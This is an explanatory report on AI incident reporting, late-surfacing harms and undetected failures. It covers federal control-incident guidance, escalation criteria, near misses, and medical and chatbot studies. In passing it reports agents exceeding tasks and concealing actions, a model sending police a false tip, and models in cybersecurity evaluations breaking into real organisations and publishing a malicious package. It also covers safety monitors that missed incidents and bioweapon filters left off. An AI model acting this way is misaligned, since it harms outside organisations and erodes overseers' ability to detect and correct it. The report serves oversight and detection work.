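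The task force's statement told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional". But it didn't mention a penalty or explain how the government would enforce the demand. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that eight days later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early 2027. On 3 November, Hoefer wrote that the government was still building its reporting system, and he mentioned no penalty against any company. For now, the statement is closer to a strong demand than an enforceable rule.

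It did lead to clearer definitions. Within a week, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside the company is affected. After an incident, the company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system.

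The federal definition of a control incident is useful because it fits both the visa applications and the false tip fairly well, while neither clearly meets any of the definitions in the European or Californian laws. The visa applications injured nobody and damaged nothing. California's clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, but the model that sent the false tip deceived the police.

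The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, for example by planting instructions on a web page. This makes sense for investigators, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. But when the report is due, a company may not know whether an attacker directed the agent, so it should report the event first and classify it later.

### When the clock starts

The false tip also shows that a reporting deadline counted from discovery does not limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Police heard about it in early October and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had notified them less than two weeks after discovering the tip, so it would have met a 15-day deadline counted from discovery.

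Almost all the delay came before discovery, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced it. It could even make matters slightly worse, because a company that must report everything it finds has a reason not to look. A standard could instead limit the time before someone reviews an agent's action. It could also require every report to state when the event happened, when staff noticed it and when they notified those affected, so that regulators could see which delays were growing.

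### Reports for learning and reports for blame

A candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers need this information to avoid the same failure. As Hoefer points out, it is just as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It finds that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more readily when the report won't lead to a fine, but regulators who want to hold companies responsible need compulsory reports and the power to punish.

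The White House combines the two in its statement, asking companies to be fully open and warning that it won't tolerate delay or inadequate corrections. A company might respond by reporting promptly but saying as little as possible about the cause.

Purely voluntary reporting is weak because developers are often the only people who can see a dangerous event and have the least incentive to disclose it. The best system would probably combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, while their staff could report near misses confidentially to a body that can't punish anyone. US aviation works roughly like this. Pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power over their licences, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

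Having several reporting channels also makes the record more complete. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Because the FAA knows how many flights there are, it can reasonably estimate the true collision rate from these reports. AI developers have no comparable figure for any kind of failure. They would benefit from more channels, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in a study of AI cloud services described by Sidhu and colleagues.

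### What incident records leave out

Most AI incident records don't state how much the system was used or how likely a failure was to be detected. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and concealed something. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

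That last finding is reassuring only about the incidents in the catalogue. An agent that did erase its logs would be less likely to appear there. METR also says it can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

The catalogue can't support a comparison between companies either. Of its 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models, so the difference may only reflect how much each company discloses. A regulator that punished companies for long incident lists would punish the most open company most. Another 18 incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Pan and colleagues recommend using such narratives to classify the causes of failure, but not to calculate rates.

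Records also differ in what they count as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count once or many times. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be one incident with a single cause, two incidents, in May and August, or 20 false filings. An engineer looking for causes would count one, whereas someone estimating the burden on the State Department would count 20. A reporting form should therefore have separate fields for the number of causes, the number of occurrences, and the number of tasks in which the failure could have happened.

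### A stress test on ten incidents

Regulators can't investigate every report, so they need criteria for choosing which ones need urgent attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such criteria identify the right cases. They combined features of AI laws and of reporting systems in health, finance and other fields into a sequence of eight criteria. An assessor asks the following questions about each incident.

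1. Did AI help cause it?
2. Is it in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer losing control? If so, escalate it immediately.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international cooperation?
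7. Did it cause permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident for an international response, alert other countries, or discard it. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They then varied the details of each case to see when the outcome would change.

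| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users made sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |
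| A platform for AI agents exposed its database | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| An army used AI to select targets | Discard |
| A company allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked well for the espionage case, which had a clear beginning and an identifiable cause and was obviously severe. They worked less well for the images and the mental health cases. No single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate, so the outcome depended on the fourth criterion, which let assessors treat many small harms as one large one. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The decision to escalate seems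 to have rested partly on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was severe.

The ricin case shows that the order of the criteria can matter. The third criterion is meant to catch help with such weapons before anyone is hurt. But nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the first criterion and never reached the third. Discarding it may have been correct, since the accused already knew some toxicology. In an emergency, though, the cause is often proven last, so a better rule would keep such a case open until someone had established whether AI contributed.

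Gomez and colleagues found similar problems in the text of current laws. Most of the definitions require harm to have occurred, but a developer may see its model help someone make a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The laws also assess incidents one at a time. Their thresholds tend to be either too vague to measure, like "serious harm" to health in the EU, or very high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that affected 10,000 people could fall well below both thresholds.

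European rules for banks avoid some of this by requiring a bank to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and by setting moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and €100,000 in losses. International health rules go further for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring a country to report any case without waiting to see whether it spreads.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they are hard to treat as incidents. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These signs would trigger an escalation rule every week, but they are too important to ignore. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies track such rates continuously and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. At ChatGPT's scale, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people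 a week. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, because each now uses its own categories.

The stress test supports these criticisms, but its ten cases can show only that a rule has a gap, not how often real incidents fall into it. The same group also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. Nearly all of the cases were serious, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. A criterion that escalated everything would have done well on most of them. A regulator could improve the test by adding several hundred minor reports and having assessors classify them independently.

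### What near misses add

With few serious incidents to learn from, organisations can study events that nearly became serious. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz argued that an accident is one draw from a range of possible events. An organisation that learns only from what happened ignores most of that range. Near misses reveal more of it and are much more common than accidents.

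Suppose a company has 50 near misses for every accident. In a year with 200 near misses, it should expect about four accidents. If a new rule halves the risk, accidents should fall to about two, but the company would have a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer even if the risk had not changed. A fall from 200 near misses to 100 would be far too large to explain by chance.

Counting near misses to judge a revised rule works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. A rule that prevents many trivial near misses could halve the count and leave the risk of a serious accident unchanged. The company also has to keep looking for near misses as hard as before, because the count may fall only because people have stopped filing reports. It would do better to count near misses separately for each type of failure and check which types have led to accidents.

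"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" points out that a near miss can be interpreted in two opposite ways. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Organisations often prefer the second, more comforting interpretation.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. Only luck had prevented a failure in the near miss, so participants were largely judging the manager by luck.

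In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. The decisions were hypothetical, and engineers making real ones have more information and more to lose. But the NASA participants made the same mistake as the students, which suggests that professional experience doesn't prevent it. How much a single event should change a risk estimate is a separate question, but the absence of injuries isn't enough reason to lower the estimate.

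The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. In one failure that OpenAI rated as low severity, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The rating may be fair, since the damage might have been limited to that machine. But if OpenAI rated the failure low because of the timeout, it was treating luck as evidence that the model's action was less serious. The false murder tip also did little harm partly by luck, because it landed in a spam folder.

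The new federal guidance on control incidents includes near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, and gives companies a way to share them with the three agencies. Those reports would be more useful if each stated what prevented the harm. If a monitor paused the agent, the near miss is some evidence that the monitor works. If a command happened to time out, the near miss should get the same investigation as a harmful incident.

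METR already grades its cases by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, rather than by results. An agent that evades routine security therefore gets a high grade even if its target turns out to be worthless. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide which near misses require a change in the rules.

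## Harms that appear late

Incident reports can describe only harm that has already surfaced, and some AI failures take months or years to cause harm. A doctor who depends on an AI assistant may overlook a growth that turns into cancer years later. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may gradually lose touch with friends. Until such harms surface, the failures that lead to them are missing from the record, and most of these missing failures are recent.

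### Why recent use looks safe

Suppose a developer releases two models 30 months apart. People use each for six months, and each causes 100 failures whose harm takes two years to surface on average. When the developer withdraws the second model, harm has surfaced from about 75 of the first model's failures but only 12 of the second's. The newer model looks about six times safer, although the two are equally dangerous.

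These figures assume an exponential lag, in which a harm that hasn't surfaced yet has the same chance of surfacing every month. If the lag averages L months, the chance that a failure has surfaced a months after it happened is 1 − e^(−a/L). When people use a model evenly for T months, its failures at withdrawal have every age from zero to T. Averaging over those ages gives:

**Share surfaced by withdrawal = 1 − (L / T)(1 − e^(−T/L))**

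With a lag of 24 months and six months of use, the share is 1 − 4(1 − e^(−0.25)), or about 12%. It rises to 31% six months after withdrawal, 46% after a year and 67% after two years.

Six months is a realistic service life. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to retire it from ChatGPT in October. Nobody has measured how long its slower harms take to appear, so the 24-month lag is only an illustration. If it were right, half of the model's failures would still not have appeared nearly 14 months after it was retired. At that pace of replacement, OpenAI would have released and retired two more models by then.

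### Correcting for the lag

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, it is standard to treat a person who has not been harmed so far as censored. This means we know they were unharmed while we watched them, but not what happened afterwards.

The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the risk of late harm when people have used a system for different lengths of time. Suppose 1,000 people started using a system two years ago and another 1,000 started a year ago. In their first year of use, 20 of the 2,000 were harmed, or 1%. Only the earlier group has had a second year, and 30 of its 990 unharmed members were harmed in that year, or about 3%. The chance of getting through both years unharmed is 0.99 × 0.97, so the two-year risk is about 4%. Dividing all 50 harms by all 2,000 people would give only 2.5%. The method requires no assumption about how the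 delays between use and harm are distributed. It requires the dates of use and harm, and it assumes that people who can no longer be tracked face the same risk as those who can.

Estimating the lag between use and visible harm requires some people whom researchers have watched for long enough. Nobody has used a six-month-old model for more than six months, so an analyst has to assume how longer lags are distributed. If the assumption is right, the true number of failures is roughly the number on record divided by the share that have surfaced so far. The table applies this correction to a model that had 12 failures on record when it was withdrawn after six months of even use.

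| Assumed lag | Share surfaced | Estimated failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 12 months on average | 21% | 56 |
| Exponential, 24 months on average | 12% | 104 |
| Exponential, 48 months on average | 6% | 200 |
| Two exponential stages of 12 months each | 3% | 367 |

The last row has the same average lag as the second, but harm must pass through two stages before it surfaces. For example, reliance may first erode a skill, and the loss of that skill may later cause an accident. Few harms get through both stages quickly, so the estimate is more than three times higher than in the second row. An analyst therefore needs to know the distribution of the lag as well as its average.

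An analyst can't tell from the record alone which row is right. We would expect 11.5 failures on record at withdrawal if there were 100 failures with a 24-month lag, and 12.0 if there were 200 with a 48-month lag. The recorded lags are misleading too, because only harms with short lags have had time to appear. In the 24-month example, the recorded lags would average about two months, and an analyst who took that as the true lag would conclude that two thirds of the failures had already surfaced. Analysts have to estimate the lag from older systems or from similar harms in other fields.

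Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used survival analysis on 903 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. That percentage understates the eventual risk, because a device authorised that summer had been on sale for only a few weeks. The median time to recall, 458 days, is probably an underestimate for the same reason.

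Their model treats the unrecalled devices as censored and lets the chance of recall change as a device ages. For a typical device with no safety reports, it estimates the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% if the maker had published a clinical study and 4.9% if there was no study. These estimates are weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the 95% intervals run from about 1% to 13% and from about 2% to 17%. The intervals are wide partly because the records include only 43 recalls, even though they go back to 1995.

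### When an early sign can replace the harm

Instead of waiting for a harm to appear, people can measure a proxy for it, which is a quantity that appears early or is easy to measure. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, drug trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, because strokes take years to occur.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate requires. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should allow us to conclude that the treatment has no effect on the true outcome. He gave four conditions for checking this:

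1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. In terms of AI, it means:

**P(harm | proxy, system) = P(harm | proxy)**

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involved heart drugs. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The trial first gave the drugs to heart attack survivors, then admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate.

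The trial then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also trigger fatal rhythms, a danger that the surrogate measure did not capture.

Without a placebo group, doctors would probably have blamed many of these deaths on the patients' heart disease. The link between the proxy and the harm had been well established for years, but this did not protect the patients, because a proxy that predicts harm under ordinary conditions can stop predicting it once someone intervenes.

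AI-assisted colonoscopy raises the same question. Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, are judged partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises the rate in many trials, but the gain is largest for very small growths. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), it is unclear whether finding more of these lowers cancer deaths, because there is no long-term follow-up. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, though removing them prevents no cancer. Prentice's fourth condition would require patients to have the same cancer risk at a given detection rate, whether that rate came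 from a careful doctor or from software. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, as a way to find out whether cancers and deaths fall.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on another proxy, users' ratings of short conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal state to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to four points. Early ratings poorly predicted even the same people's later ratings, so they are unlikely to predict well-being a year later.

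A developer could validate a proxy by checking, over many past models, whether a change in the proxy was followed by a matching change in harm. But a developer that releases two models a year would need five years to collect ten comparisons, and would then have to wait for the last harms to appear. Until then, a regulator can reasonably hold a system back because of a bad proxy reading, but should give a good reading much less weight.

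### Whether AI erodes doctors' skills

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that deskilling is a slow harm that also hides other harms. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that develops when satisfactory experience makes people rely on a system more than is warranted. They say severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews the most direct evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

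The review calls this an early signal because the study was not randomised and covered only a few months in one country. The season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The mix is a particular concern because the centres examined some patients with the tool and others without it once it arrived, and the two groups may have differed.

A longer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

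| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate without AI had changed significantly. However, the interval around the result for experienced endoscopists is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced, ordinary learning could have masked some deskilling, since an average of 17 months passed between the first phase and the last.

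Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to reassure a hospital that plans to keep the AI, but it would matter for a standard, because regular unaided practice might then be enough to maintain the skill.

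The Norwegian measure is also indirect, because it uses polyps of 5 millimetres or more as a proxy for adenomas, which are themselves a proxy for cancer. Neither study followed patients long enough to show whether anyone developed a cancer that a doctor had missed.

### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Randomised trials of chatbots have so far lasted about a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest one run with a developer. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

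People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so people who were becoming lonelier may simply have talked to it more. On average, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time spent with other people. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether it caused either change. The voice versions appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. But that comparison adjusts for time spent using the chatbot, which voice itself increased, so it loses some of the protection of randomisation.

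Kirk and colleagues' trial provides stronger evidence on design. It assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations every weekday for four weeks with versions of one model that differed in warmth. The warm versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by six points out of 100, and the wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the interval excludes an average change larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

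Attachment can grow within a month, but on average that is too soon for it to damage or improve mental health. It might be an early sign of later harm, or it might be harmless. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

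In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those still engaged a year later reported lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The effect through this path was small: initial use one standard deviation higher was associated with later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

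Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends and turned to chatbots. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and the most intensive users were the least likely to return. A statistical correction can account for these losses only if its assumptions about the missing people are right. The researchers could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year, so the results may cover more than one version of the product.

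### AI medical devices after approval

AI products sold as medical devices already fall under a long-established system for finding harm after sale. The FDA requires a manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five days when urgent action is needed to protect public health. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

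Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined incident reports for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, over 98% of which involved fewer than five devices. As with other incident records, these counts can't show which devices are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often the devices are used. Two reports were classed as deaths, and in both cases the family or the maker considered the death unrelated to the device.

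The database is particularly poor for studying late harm. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that each report has separate fields for the date of the event and the date of the report, which an analyst needs to estimate reporting delay. But Babic and colleagues found that 32% of the AI reports gave no event date, compared with 22% for devices in general. None gave the event's location, so nobody can use the reports to check whether a device fails more often in hospitals unlike those where its maker tested it.

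Some failures go unreported because no single case reveals them. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, yet no single prediction is a malfunction, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. Only someone who compares many predictions with later diagnoses would notice the error. A gradual decline in accuracy as the patient population changes goes unreported for the same reason. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data and conditions of use, and on how well the device performs for different groups.

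Recalls give a rough idea of how much the reports miss. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have found the fault before it hurt anyone, and matching by device name may have missed some reports. Even so, a regulator watching only those databases would have had no warning of problems with half of the recalled devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier study, found that 5.2% of devices had reported adverse events by July 2023, while 5.8% had been recalled.

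### Staged release, registries and follow-up studies

Staged release, in which a developer gives a new system to a few users first, is better at limiting the damage from slow harms than at revealing them. If 1% of users try a model for six months and failures take an average of 24 months to surface, only 12% of the pilot's failures will have surfaced when everyone else gets access. Waiting for half of them to surface would delay the full release by another 14 months, and the developer would probably have a newer model by then. Long pilots make more sense for systems that change slowly, such as medical devices.

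A staged release is more informative if the developer chooses the early users at random and keeps following those who had to wait. Those who waited then form the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. But they go without a useful product while they wait, and the comparison weakens if they use a competitor's chatbot instead.

Registries record every use of a treatment, including the uneventful ones, so they supply the exposure figures that MAUDE lacks. The Norwegian trial drew on Gastronet, a national registry of endoscopies that doctors fill in as part of routine work. This made it affordable to study 5,013 examinations, and the registry can keep collecting results after a hospital replaces its software. But only 47% of patients returned the registry's questionnaire. The registry also includes patients without asking their consent, though they can opt out. Many people would object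 to a similar registry that linked their private chatbot conversations to their health records.

Follow-up studies can ask people about things that no registry records, such as loneliness, but they are expensive or lose many participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) states that each participant in the four-week trial received $100, or about $98,000 for 981 people before staff costs. The year-long Character.AI study paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, about $9,000 in all, and lost most of its participants. Such studies are also too small to detect rare harms reliably. If none of 439 people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

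For common but gradual harms, a standard could therefore require developers of widely used chatbots to pay for independent follow-up studies, with enough money to keep heavy users taking part. For rare harms, a registry is more practical, provided it records which version of the system each person used and when. The developer should also have to keep those records for several years after retiring a model. If it deletes them when it retires the model, nobody will be able to trace the failures that have yet to surface, which are 88% of the total in the six-month example.

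## Failures nobody noticed

People discover some harms late and others never. A person may follow bad advice from a chatbot without ever learning that it was bad. An agent may break into a computer without the owner noticing. A company with no recorded failures may have safe systems, or its staff may be poor at finding failures.

How much an empty record proves depends on the detection probability. If N failures have occurred and staff notice each one with probability d, independently of the others, then:

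**P(empty record) = (1 − d)^N**

If staff have a 50% chance of noticing each failure, they will miss all of ten failures only about once in a thousand times, so an empty record is strong evidence that fewer than ten occurred. If the chance is 5%, they will miss all ten about 60% of the time. If nobody is looking, the record will be empty however many failures there were.

Someone has to test the detection to tell a safe system from one whose failures go unnoticed. They can search the same logs again with a different method, or plant known failures and count how many the staff find.

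### Anthropic's transcript searches

In 2026, Anthropic searched its old test logs three times for the same kind of failure. The tests were cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Some models attacked real organisations.

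| Search | What prompted it | What Anthropic searched | New break-ins found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three, the earliest from April |
| August | Collecting transcripts for METR | A batch that the July search had missed | One, from January |
| Wider search | The January incident | About 481 million transcripts | None of similar or worse severity |

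Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. Anthropic began it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified all three incidents the next day. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The third involved an internal research model, which stopped once it identified its target as real.

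The earliest of these break-ins had gone unnoticed for about three months, although Anthropic found it within a day once it looked. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, the January incident, which Anthropic found about seven months after it happened. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the July search quickly, and the agent missed the batch of transcripts containing this incident, which came from runs that also had internet access. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private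 information.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again shows that the search could detect at least some real failures. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four incidents also came from exercises built by the same company, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's logs don't contain dozens of similar break-ins, but almost no evidence about failures that don't involve the internet, such as a model falsifying its results inside a closed environment.

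Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had sampled 1% of its runs, it would have had about a 7% chance of finding any of the seven, even if its reviewers recognised every break-in they saw.

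Better monitors would have helped. Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the three incidents from the July search. Those that block actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which checks for sabotage and recklessness afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers the most worrying, which involved Mythos 5.

These delays weaken any argument that relies on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, partly on the basis of experience with earlier models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company didn't notice its models hacking real organisations until events at OpenAI prompted it to check, and asks whether it would notice other misbehaviour. The objection is fair, because experience supports the argument only to the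 extent that Anthropic was able to detect such misalignment. However, misalignment that affected most of a model's work would be easier to spot than seven runs among hundreds of thousands.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few developers could afford a search of this size. A smaller developer with no incidents on record may have searched less, so a regulator should ask every developer how it searched.

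### Filters that were off for eleven months

The August report also revealed that some of Anthropic's safeguards had not been running. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had no screening that could have stopped even a low-level attacker.

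A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the recording of flagged conversations. The detection probability on those platforms was therefore zero, and the record would have been empty no matter what the contractors had asked.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

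This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 would have flagged a real attempt. Anthropic can use the testing exercises to estimate how likely that is, because it can find out how many dangerous requests its testers made. If they made 500 and Sonnet 5 flagged 378, for example, it caught about 76% of them. It would probably catch a smaller share of requests from a careful attacker, who has more reason than a tester to disguise them.

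Reading unflagged exchanges at random would add little. If staff read 3,000 and found none harmful, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 1,000, or 133,000 harmful exchanges in all.

Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now rates the risk in February as low, or "low but not negligible" in the wording translated from Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. (Its separate rating for misalignment also rose from very low to low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

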